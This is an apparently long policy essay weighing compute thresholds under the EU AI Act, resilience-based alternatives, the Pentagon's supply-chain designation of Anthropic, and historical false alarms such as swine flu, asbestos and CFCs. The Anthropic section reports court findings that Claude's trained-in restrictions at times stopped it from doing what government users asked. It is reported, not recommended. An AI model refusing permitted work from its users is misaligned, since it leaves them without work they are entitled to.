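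Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. A calculation from hardware use gives a similar estimate. Meta reported about 31 million hours of chip time, or 1.1 × 10^11 seconds. Each chip could perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of the maximum. Multiplying the three figures gives about 4.4 × 10^25. The two methods differ by about 16%, which makes no difference for this model but could determine whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it. The European Commission suggests both methods and lets developers choose.

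Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.

### What training compute misses

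Compute became a proxy for ability because models trained with more of it have generally performed better on tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives this as the reason compute is useful. But the link weakens as developers find better methods. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming, though its training compute was well below the EU threshold. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, then after two years a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 operations using an eighth as many.

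A developer can also train a small model on text generated by a large one. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 operations to the small model's total, or 8% of the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidance, the far larger number of operations used to train the large model does not count toward the small model's total. If the text is publicly available, the operations used to generate it don't count either.

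The Act deals better with later training, at least when the original developer does it. The Commission treats everything descended from the same large training run as one model, so further training by that developer adds to the total. A different company that modifies the model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore retrain it with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, more than the threshold for a new model, and normally not become responsible for the result. The Commission says that few modifications now reach a third and that it may change its approach.

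No such adjustment exists for computation used when a model runs. Many recent models solve harder problems when they work on each one for longer, and a user can run many copies at once. None of this adds to the training total, so a model's practical abilities can grow substantially without moving it closer to the threshold.

Developers can also aim to stay just below the threshold of 10^25 operations. A model with 70 billion parameters crosses it when trained on about 23.8 trillion tokens. A developer that stopped at 23 trillion would use 9.7 × 10^24 operations and avoid the extra duties, and its model would be only slightly less capable. Companies competing to build the most capable model will usually have to go far beyond 10^25, so this problem matters more for companies some way behind, whose models may still be dangerous.

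Outsiders have difficulty checking any of these figures. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 operations but rates the estimate as low-precision, because it inferred the compute partly from the model's test scores. Those scores measure capability, which regulators had adopted compute to approximate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups and others. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

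Even a verified figure would determine only which models the duties apply to. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers still partly define what "frontier" and compliance mean, and decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes that they disclose these choices in a common format. Douglas's study of the rat livers gives a similar reason for disclosure in toxicology.

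### A number as a first filter

Defenders of the threshold can accept most of this, because the Act does not rely on the number alone. Developers can rebut the presumption when a harmless model exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. On this view, compute is a useful first screen even though it flags some harmless models and someone still has to examine the ones it flags. California's SB 53 also uses a compute threshold, set higher at 10^26 operations.

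This answers the complaint about false alarms well, because a developer has the best information about its model and every reason to present evidence that it is harmless. It works less well for missed warnings, because the European Commission does not expect developers below the threshold to notify it. Someone else has to notice that an efficient model is as capable as the leading ones. The Commission must then make a case under Annex XIII, with the same delays and disputes that a threshold was supposed to avoid.

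The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the expert panel that could help had only "recently held its first meeting" when the European Commission issued the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) the following summer.

The threshold also covers more models every year, because it is fixed while training runs grow. Nobody publishes an official count, but Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, and the number has certainly risen since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

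This doesn't fit the Act's own definition, under which a model has high-impact capabilities only if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Few of several hundred models could meet that definition. A relative threshold like the one for banks would fit it better. It could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. But it would drop older models as the largest run grew, even if they were still as dangerous, and a developer couldn't predict whether its model would be covered without knowing what its rivals were doing.

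The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission prioritised a review of the compute threshold for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The order of work is questionable, because raising the threshold would remove some false alarms but would not help to catch efficient models, and better criteria would be needed to do that.

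### Enforcement so far

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice or in another adequate way. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

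Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers with systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

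Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2027. The European Commission treats all versions from one large training run as the same model, so it accepts that a version released now under a new name may still qualify for the later deadline.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced that it has designated any model by decision. Its power to designate models below the threshold therefore seems untested. Without a list, a bank or hospital choosing an AI model can't look up whether the EU classes it as a systemic risk, and researchers can't tell the Commission which models it has missed.

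## The view that governments should build defences instead of listing technologies

The EU's threshold applies to AI models based on how much computing was used to train them, regardless of how people use them. Some critics think governments should not list a technology with so many uses. The same model can help a hospital find flaws in its software and help a criminal exploit them. If a listing leads to restrictions, both may lose the tool, and the hospital still has to worry about criminals who use another model, an older method or a bribed employee. Tested backups and faster repairs would help against all of them without anyone having to predict the attack. FSOC prefers to regulate activities before firms for a similar reason, since a risky practice can move from one firm to another.

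### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for this view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. Many predicted dangers never arrive, and a society that spends heavily on preventing them will have less left to deal with the many real dangers that nobody predicted. Wildavsky thought that wealth, knowledge and skilled people protect a society against almost any danger, and that forbidding people to try things until they are proven safe slows the growth of all three.

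Suppose a country faces 20 possible disasters, one of which will happen, and can afford either four targeted measures or one general programme. Each targeted measure prevents 90% of the damage from one disaster and none from the others, while the general programme prevents 30% of the damage from any of them. If officials choose the four targets at random, they have a one-in-five chance of including the right disaster and prevent 18% of the damage on average, which is less than the general programme would prevent. If they can forecast well enough to have a one-in-two chance, they prevent 45% on average, and the targeted measures are better. The two options are equal when the chance is one in three.

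Wildavsky still favoured anticipation where officials could confidently predict a danger and knew what to do about it, so he would have wanted evidence on both points before officials took a stronger measure. A chemical's long half-life is enough to begin some of the listing procedures described earlier, but it would not have satisfied him by itself.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new tool. They present this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and try to make testable predictions.

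Because people disagree about where AI is heading, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help in many possible futures. These include reporting AI incidents, building more technical expertise in government, and helping defenders who want to use AI. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal in its own right. They oppose nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, partly because it could leave many services dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw would expose them all.

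A reviewer for Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes. The argument doesn't depend entirely on AI being a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison with past technologies but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous when attackers are getting faster.

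Kapoor and Narayanan make the case against restrictions more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck. They estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to license models and restrict those whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download.

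Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed a piece of software unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found flaws at a scale no person can match. Anyone can download them, but they became standard tools for defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The precedent is encouraging, but a fuzzer only finds crashes, and an attacker still has to work out how to exploit them. AI models can do some of that work too. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

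A delay of a few months may also be more useful than they suggest. That is long enough for a software company to fix a widely used program, though not for a hospital to replace old equipment. They partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience an under-emphasised defence and suggest that governments have neglected it because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. They think decades of accumulated procedures and veto points have left the US government bad at all three. Restrictions on AI companies look easier because the executive branch can impose them alone. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair the ordinary policymaking process, which governments will also need for later technologies.

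### What evidence would justify more

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability above which they would support restrictions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes their book *AI Snake Oil*, which calls estimating the probability of catastrophe from AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks) "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate an estimate. This objection rules out the simplest form of the error-cost rule.

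Instead, their May 2026 essay sets a higher bar for justifying "extraordinary" measures, which act on anticipated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypass the normal process of lawmaking. Evidence that a harm has already happened, or a demonstration of it, would therefore weaken their objection, as would evidence that no less restrictive measure could deal with the danger. They regard US export controls on AI chips as a modest intervention, and voluntary testing before release as milder than most.

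They don't say what finding would justify licensing or limits on downloadable models, although they ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. But their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new AI capability, and on whether society can build resilience. Evidence that attackers were gaining more and that defences could not catch up would weaken that argument and strengthen the case for urgent action, but it would not by itself show that restrictions work.

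### Do listings protect established companies?

Economists have argued since George Stigler's work in 1971 that established companies often turn regulation to their own advantage. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $50 million. Peter Wallison, a former general counsel of the US Treasury, thought investors would take a listing by FSOC as a sign that the government would rescue the company, which could then borrow more cheaply than its rivals.

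MetLife's lawsuit is evidence against the claim that listing protects incumbents, since the company would have had little reason to fight a listing that helped it overall. The EU's compute threshold also exempts most small developers from the heaviest duties. A licensing system is more likely to protect incumbents, because newcomers must pay for approval before they can sell anything.

### The Pentagon lists Anthropic

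Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's treatment of the AI developer Anthropic as a worrying example of state control. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It then demanded the right to "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened that if the company refused, he would either list it as a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide the service. Anthropic refused two days later, and on 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

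| | Section 3252 (enacted after a 2010 Senate report) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Less intrusive measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
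| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Neither definition requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. The Pentagon relied mainly on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited the company's insistence on its restrictions, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in one operation.

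Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every new version first. In the California case, the government did not rebut this evidence but argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open refusal to accept a contract term. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and nothing in its records showed that officials had considered milder measures. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that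 task to the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The day after the designation, he told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found no sign of malice, but malice did not matter under the majority's reading of the law. The trade association CCIA's article *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)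 explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply to operate or control skilfully.

Anthropic's lack of remote access did not settle the case either, because the company shapes each new version through training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" with the company rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation because of the timing, as an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and acted against it only when the negotiations failed.

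Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other verbs in the 2018 law, and concluded that the word covered only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under a broader reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. The designation under the 2018 law remains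 in force unless the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes.

### What the case can show

Under both laws, the government lists a supplier rather than a technology. The Pentagon could keep buying similar models from Anthropic's rivals, and neither court had to decide whether frontier AI threatens the public. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a government should designate frontier AI as a systemic risk.

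The dispute is better evidence about how to write a designation power. The facts before the two courts were largely the same, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Much of the difference between the courts' conclusions came from the words "adversary" and "any person". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. The same is true of every leading AI model, so under a broad definition an official could use such reasoning against almost any AI supplier.

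Whether Hegseth misused the power is still in dispute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker one for a designation, which also keeps other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing, weighing the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict. Under the error-cost rule, though, the listing's only benefit is what it adds beyond not buying Claude. The government said that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael did not mention this problem in his memo.

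The case is also weak evidence of how often authorities abuse such powers. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer and made the threat during their negotiations. FSOC and the European Chemicals Agency don't normally list companies or substances to win a contract dispute, and both have to follow longer procedures. A legislature could reduce the risk of abuse by barring officials who negotiate with a company from taking part in the decision to list it.

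### Defences need priorities too

A government that chooses resilience still has to decide what to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan want better security for hospitals and power grids, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. A finance ministry can't pay for all of this at once, so the government has to compare how likely each threat is, how much damage it would do and how much a given defence would help. That comparison requires much of the same evidence as a designation. The resulting list can name threats instead of technologies. If it only guides spending and places no duties on companies, a false alarm does less harm, so weaker evidence can justify an entry.

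Building resilience also burdens people who did not create the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting AI companies for what criminals do with their models, but hospitals and DNA suppliers are no more to blame, and they would have to pay for or carry out some of the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has done little so far to improve resilience. A formal warning, such as the European Systemic Risk Board's on frontier AI, may help overcome that inertia.

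The hardest cases for this view are harms that leave no chance to recover. Wildavsky's trial and error works only if people survive the error and can correct it. Suppose general defences prevent 500 units of damage a year by halving the damage from ordinary disasters, but do nothing about a catastrophe that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 10 million units. The catastrophe's expected damage is 10,000 units a year, so a measure that made it a tenth less likely would prevent 1,000, twice as much as the general defences. If the chance is one in 10,000, the same measure prevents only 100. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can make such estimates for AGI, but choosing the general defences for that reason assumes that the chance is low.

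The defences that advocates of this view propose against biological attacks rely partly on prevention. A DNA supplier that screens its orders and refuses a suspicious one stops an attack before it starts, and the screening has to be in place before anyone has carried out such an attack with AI's help.

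## How often early alarms are wrong, and what each kind of error costs

Wildavsky favoured resilience partly because he thought many predicted dangers never arrive. If he was right, authorities that list technologies early will often list the wrong ones. Supporters of hazard lists and early declarations expect false alarms to be rare, or at least to do little harm. A few researchers have tried to check both sides' claims against the historical record.

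### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published case studies in which authorities had failed to act on early warnings. The editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) then looked for such examples by interviewing experts and searching the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation". They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of works, including one by Wildavsky.

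Hansen and Tickner, two of the three researchers, presented the results again for the Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They defined a false alarm as a case in which an authority took a regulatory measure against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies where these existed, then against national reviews, and then against journal articles.

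| Verdict | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | 13% | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and should not stop authorities from taking warranted precautions. But if all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of all cases.

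That is an extreme assumption. The undecided cases include BSE (mad cow disease), which scientists now widely accept as the cause of a brain disease that has killed more than 170 people in Britain. The evidence on mobile phones has moved the other way. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that they probably do not cause brain cancer. But phones would count as a false alarm only if an authority had regulated them because of the suspected risk.

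### Why neither figure is an error rate

To find out how often precaution goes wrong, researchers would have to divide the number of needless measures by the total number of precautionary measures. Hansen and colleagues started with cases that somebody had already called false alarms, so they left out measures that nobody had disputed, whether needed or needless.

Suppose authorities took 1,000 precautionary measures, critics complained about 88, and 36 of those 88 were needless. If the other 912 measures were all justified, the error rate would be 3.6%. The rate would be 33.6% if 300 of them were also needless, and the study is consistent with both rates.

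The number of false alarms also depends on how much evidence regulators demanded before acting. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false alarms, and that court review and cost-benefit analysis hold back precautionary measures. This could explain why Hansen and Tickner found so few false alarms, but it weakens their case for more precaution. A well-informed authority that acts only when it is at least 90% sure should be wrong no more than one time in ten. If it starts acting when it is only 10% sure, it could be wrong up to nine times in ten, and no one could predict that from its earlier record.

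The chapter's definition of a false alarm covers only risks that turn out not to exist, so a ban that cost billions and prevented a single death would not count. The definition leaves out regulation that is too strict for a small risk, which is a common complaint and a kind of error the chapter mentions at the start.

The definition also excludes simply adding a substance to a list of chemicals of concern, although it counts bans, restrictions and compulsory labels as regulatory measures. The study's total therefore omits mistaken listings that carry no further duty, such as any errors in IARC's classifications, and provides little evidence about how often they occur.

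A false alarm can do harm even when no authority restricts the technology. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because no authority restricted the vaccine.

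### A published criticism and another count

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the study classified risks as real too readily. It sometimes did so because nobody had found a safe level of exposure, or because it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Such criteria could make a non-existent risk look real. The study's entry for the flavouring monosodium glutamate seems to support Cox, since it counts the flavouring as a real risk although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

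Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. But their study gives good reason to distrust published lists of false alarms, because the 88 cases include global warming, the destruction of the ozone layer, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his 2004 book, he examined 31 public warnings about health and technology from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had chosen them because they were controversial, whether or not anyone thought them false. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, an error rate of 42%. The sample is still small, and many of the warnings never led to a formal decision.

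An authority could tolerate an error rate that high. If it had listed the subject of all 31 warnings, 18 listings would have been useful and 13 needless. Under the error-cost rule, listing all 31 would be worthwhile unless a needless listing does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a useful one prevents.

Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved valid more often than those from government officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage made no difference to how often warnings proved valid. An authority could use the source of a warning to improve its first estimate of the probability of harm, but Mazur's sample is too small to support a precise adjustment.

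### The four accepted cases

Two of the four false alarms were mistakes about a hazard. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the way it causes cancer in rats does not apply to people. In 1968 US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food in studies had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, by which time reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat.

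The other two were forecasts that did not come true. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant extra maize because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed. The fourth case was the swine flu programme of 1976.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that authorities can quickly catch over-regulation. Authorities did so in the two forecasting cases, because one season showed that the forecast was wrong. But scientists can take as long to clear a product as to prove it dangerous. Congress did not remove the saccharin label until 2000, 23 years after requiring it, and the next approvals for food irradiation took about 15 years.

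### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people. Blood tests indicated it had spread to more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding area.

On 24 March 1976, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population, about 200 million people. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the programme's budget at $137 million. David Sencer had recommended the programme as head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), so the paper is an insider's defence. It quotes a memo to the health secretary, which argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary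 death and illness".

The figures available at the time supported that argument. The 1968 influenza pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the $137 million programme could prevent a loss of that size, it was worth funding as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5%. If it could prevent only half the loss, the chance had to be above 7%. With thresholds this low, the absence of a pandemic does not show that Ford was wrong to prepare for one.

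The 1976 swine flu programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. By mid-December, CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and six patients had died. The syndrome affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the eventual number of cases among vaccinated people at 450.

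Federal, state and local agencies spent more than $124 million on the programme, and the roughly 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost about another $100 million. The total of about $224 million, which doesn't count the deaths and injuries, raises the first threshold from 3.5% to nearly 6%.

The decision to inject people was harder to defend than the decision to make the vaccine. One government adviser had suggested storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, and they had serious grounds for concern. In 1957, influenza had broken out widely before doctors could use more than about a quarter of the vaccine. But by October 1976 no wider outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix, and six volunteers infected with the virus in a British trial had developed only minor symptoms. Storing the vaccine would have saved less money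 than cancelling it, but it would have injured nobody if the virus had not spread.

Some of the harm lasted longer. Mazur warns that false alarms damage regulators' credibility and their ability to handle the next danger. Discover describes an enduring backlash against flu vaccination. The programme also had benefits, including a national disease surveillance system and new research into Guillain-Barré syndrome.

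### Asbestos

Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with an early warning from 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was damaging workers' lungs. Britain banned all asbestos about a century later. By then, researchers expected asbestos to cause between 250,000 and 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years.

The evidence became much stronger during that century:

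| Date | Evidence | British response |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Factory inspector reports lung damage | No asbestos regulations |
| 1930 | 66% of workers employed for 20 years or more have asbestosis, a lung disease | Dust rules in 1931, with only two prosecutions by 1968 |
| 1955 | Workers exposed for 20 years or more have ten times the normal risk of lung cancer | No new rules until 1969 |
| 1960–64 | Most experts come to accept that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal within a year | New limits in 1969 that ignore cancer |
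| 1986 | IARC concludes that all three main types of asbestos cause cancer | Tighter rules in 1987 and 1989, and a full ban in 1999 |

Deane's report would have justified an inexpensive survey of workers' health. By 1930 there was strong evidence for enforcing dust controls, and by 1964 a strong case for a ban. Britain failed for decades to act on evidence that would have met even a strict threshold, so the asbestos case supports acting on strong evidence more than it supports listing products on weak evidence.

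Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so many people who died after 1964 had breathed the dust before then. A ban based on the cancer evidence would have come too late for them, but earlier dust controls, properly enforced, might have saved some of them.

Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 rather than 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. That is about 1,200 victims for each year of delay. The earlier ban would also have saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which had an interest in a high figure. A full account would also subtract the benefits of asbestos, such as fire protection, though Gee and Greenberg say substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s.

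In the United States, a demanding legal standard also delayed a ban. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not adequately considered less burdensome measures. In 2024, the agency announced a ban on the one type still in use, a move that Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* welcomed. Mines worldwide still produced 1.3 million tonnes of asbestos in 2023, according to OSHwiki.

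### Chlorofluorocarbons

The case of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, is a better argument for acting on incomplete evidence. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet observed this, and scientists did not expect noticeable losses until around the mid-twenty-first century.

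The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased out CFCs in most spray cans, but other uses continued to grow. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs.

Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, calculated what would have happened if the whole world had started replacing CFCs in 1975. They assumed companies would use substitutes and methods feasible at about that time. They estimated how much gas each use would have released, including slow leaks from old foam and refrigerators, and how much ozone-destroying chlorine would have reached the upper atmosphere.

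In this scenario, chlorine peaks at a level about 20% lower over the middle latitudes and 30% lower over the poles. The ozone layer recovers about 20 years sooner and the Antarctic hole closes about 25 years sooner, so the twelve-year delay prolonged the damage by more than twelve years. Even with an immediate response, the hole still forms, largely because of CFCs used before the warning.

Willi and colleagues do not criticise governments for waiting, since the science was uncertain and nobody had a credible estimate of the cost of replacing CFCs. Their assumptions about technology are cautious, but they also assume that every country would have acted at once, which the actual response to the 1974 warning makes doubtful.

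The swine flu programme cost far less than the delay over asbestos. But the European Environment Agency chose the historical cases in *Late lessons from early warnings* because authorities had missed a real danger, so the cases can't show that missed warnings usually cost more than false alarms. The Agency argues, much as Public Citizen did about FSOC, that the costs of prevention are easier to see than the costs of inaction. But false alarms can also do harm that is hard to see, since nobody can identify the patients whom a wrongly banned medicine would have saved.

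### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent about $300 billion preparing, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Only minor problems occurred on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

A quiet New Year was poor evidence for that conclusion, because it was likely if the danger was imaginary and also if the danger was real but the repairs had worked. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would fail seriously, and that repairs would prevent this 95% of the time. If a country that had made the repairs had no serious failures, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. Now suppose an unprepared country had only a 20% chance of a quiet night if the danger was real.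 A quiet night there would lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%.

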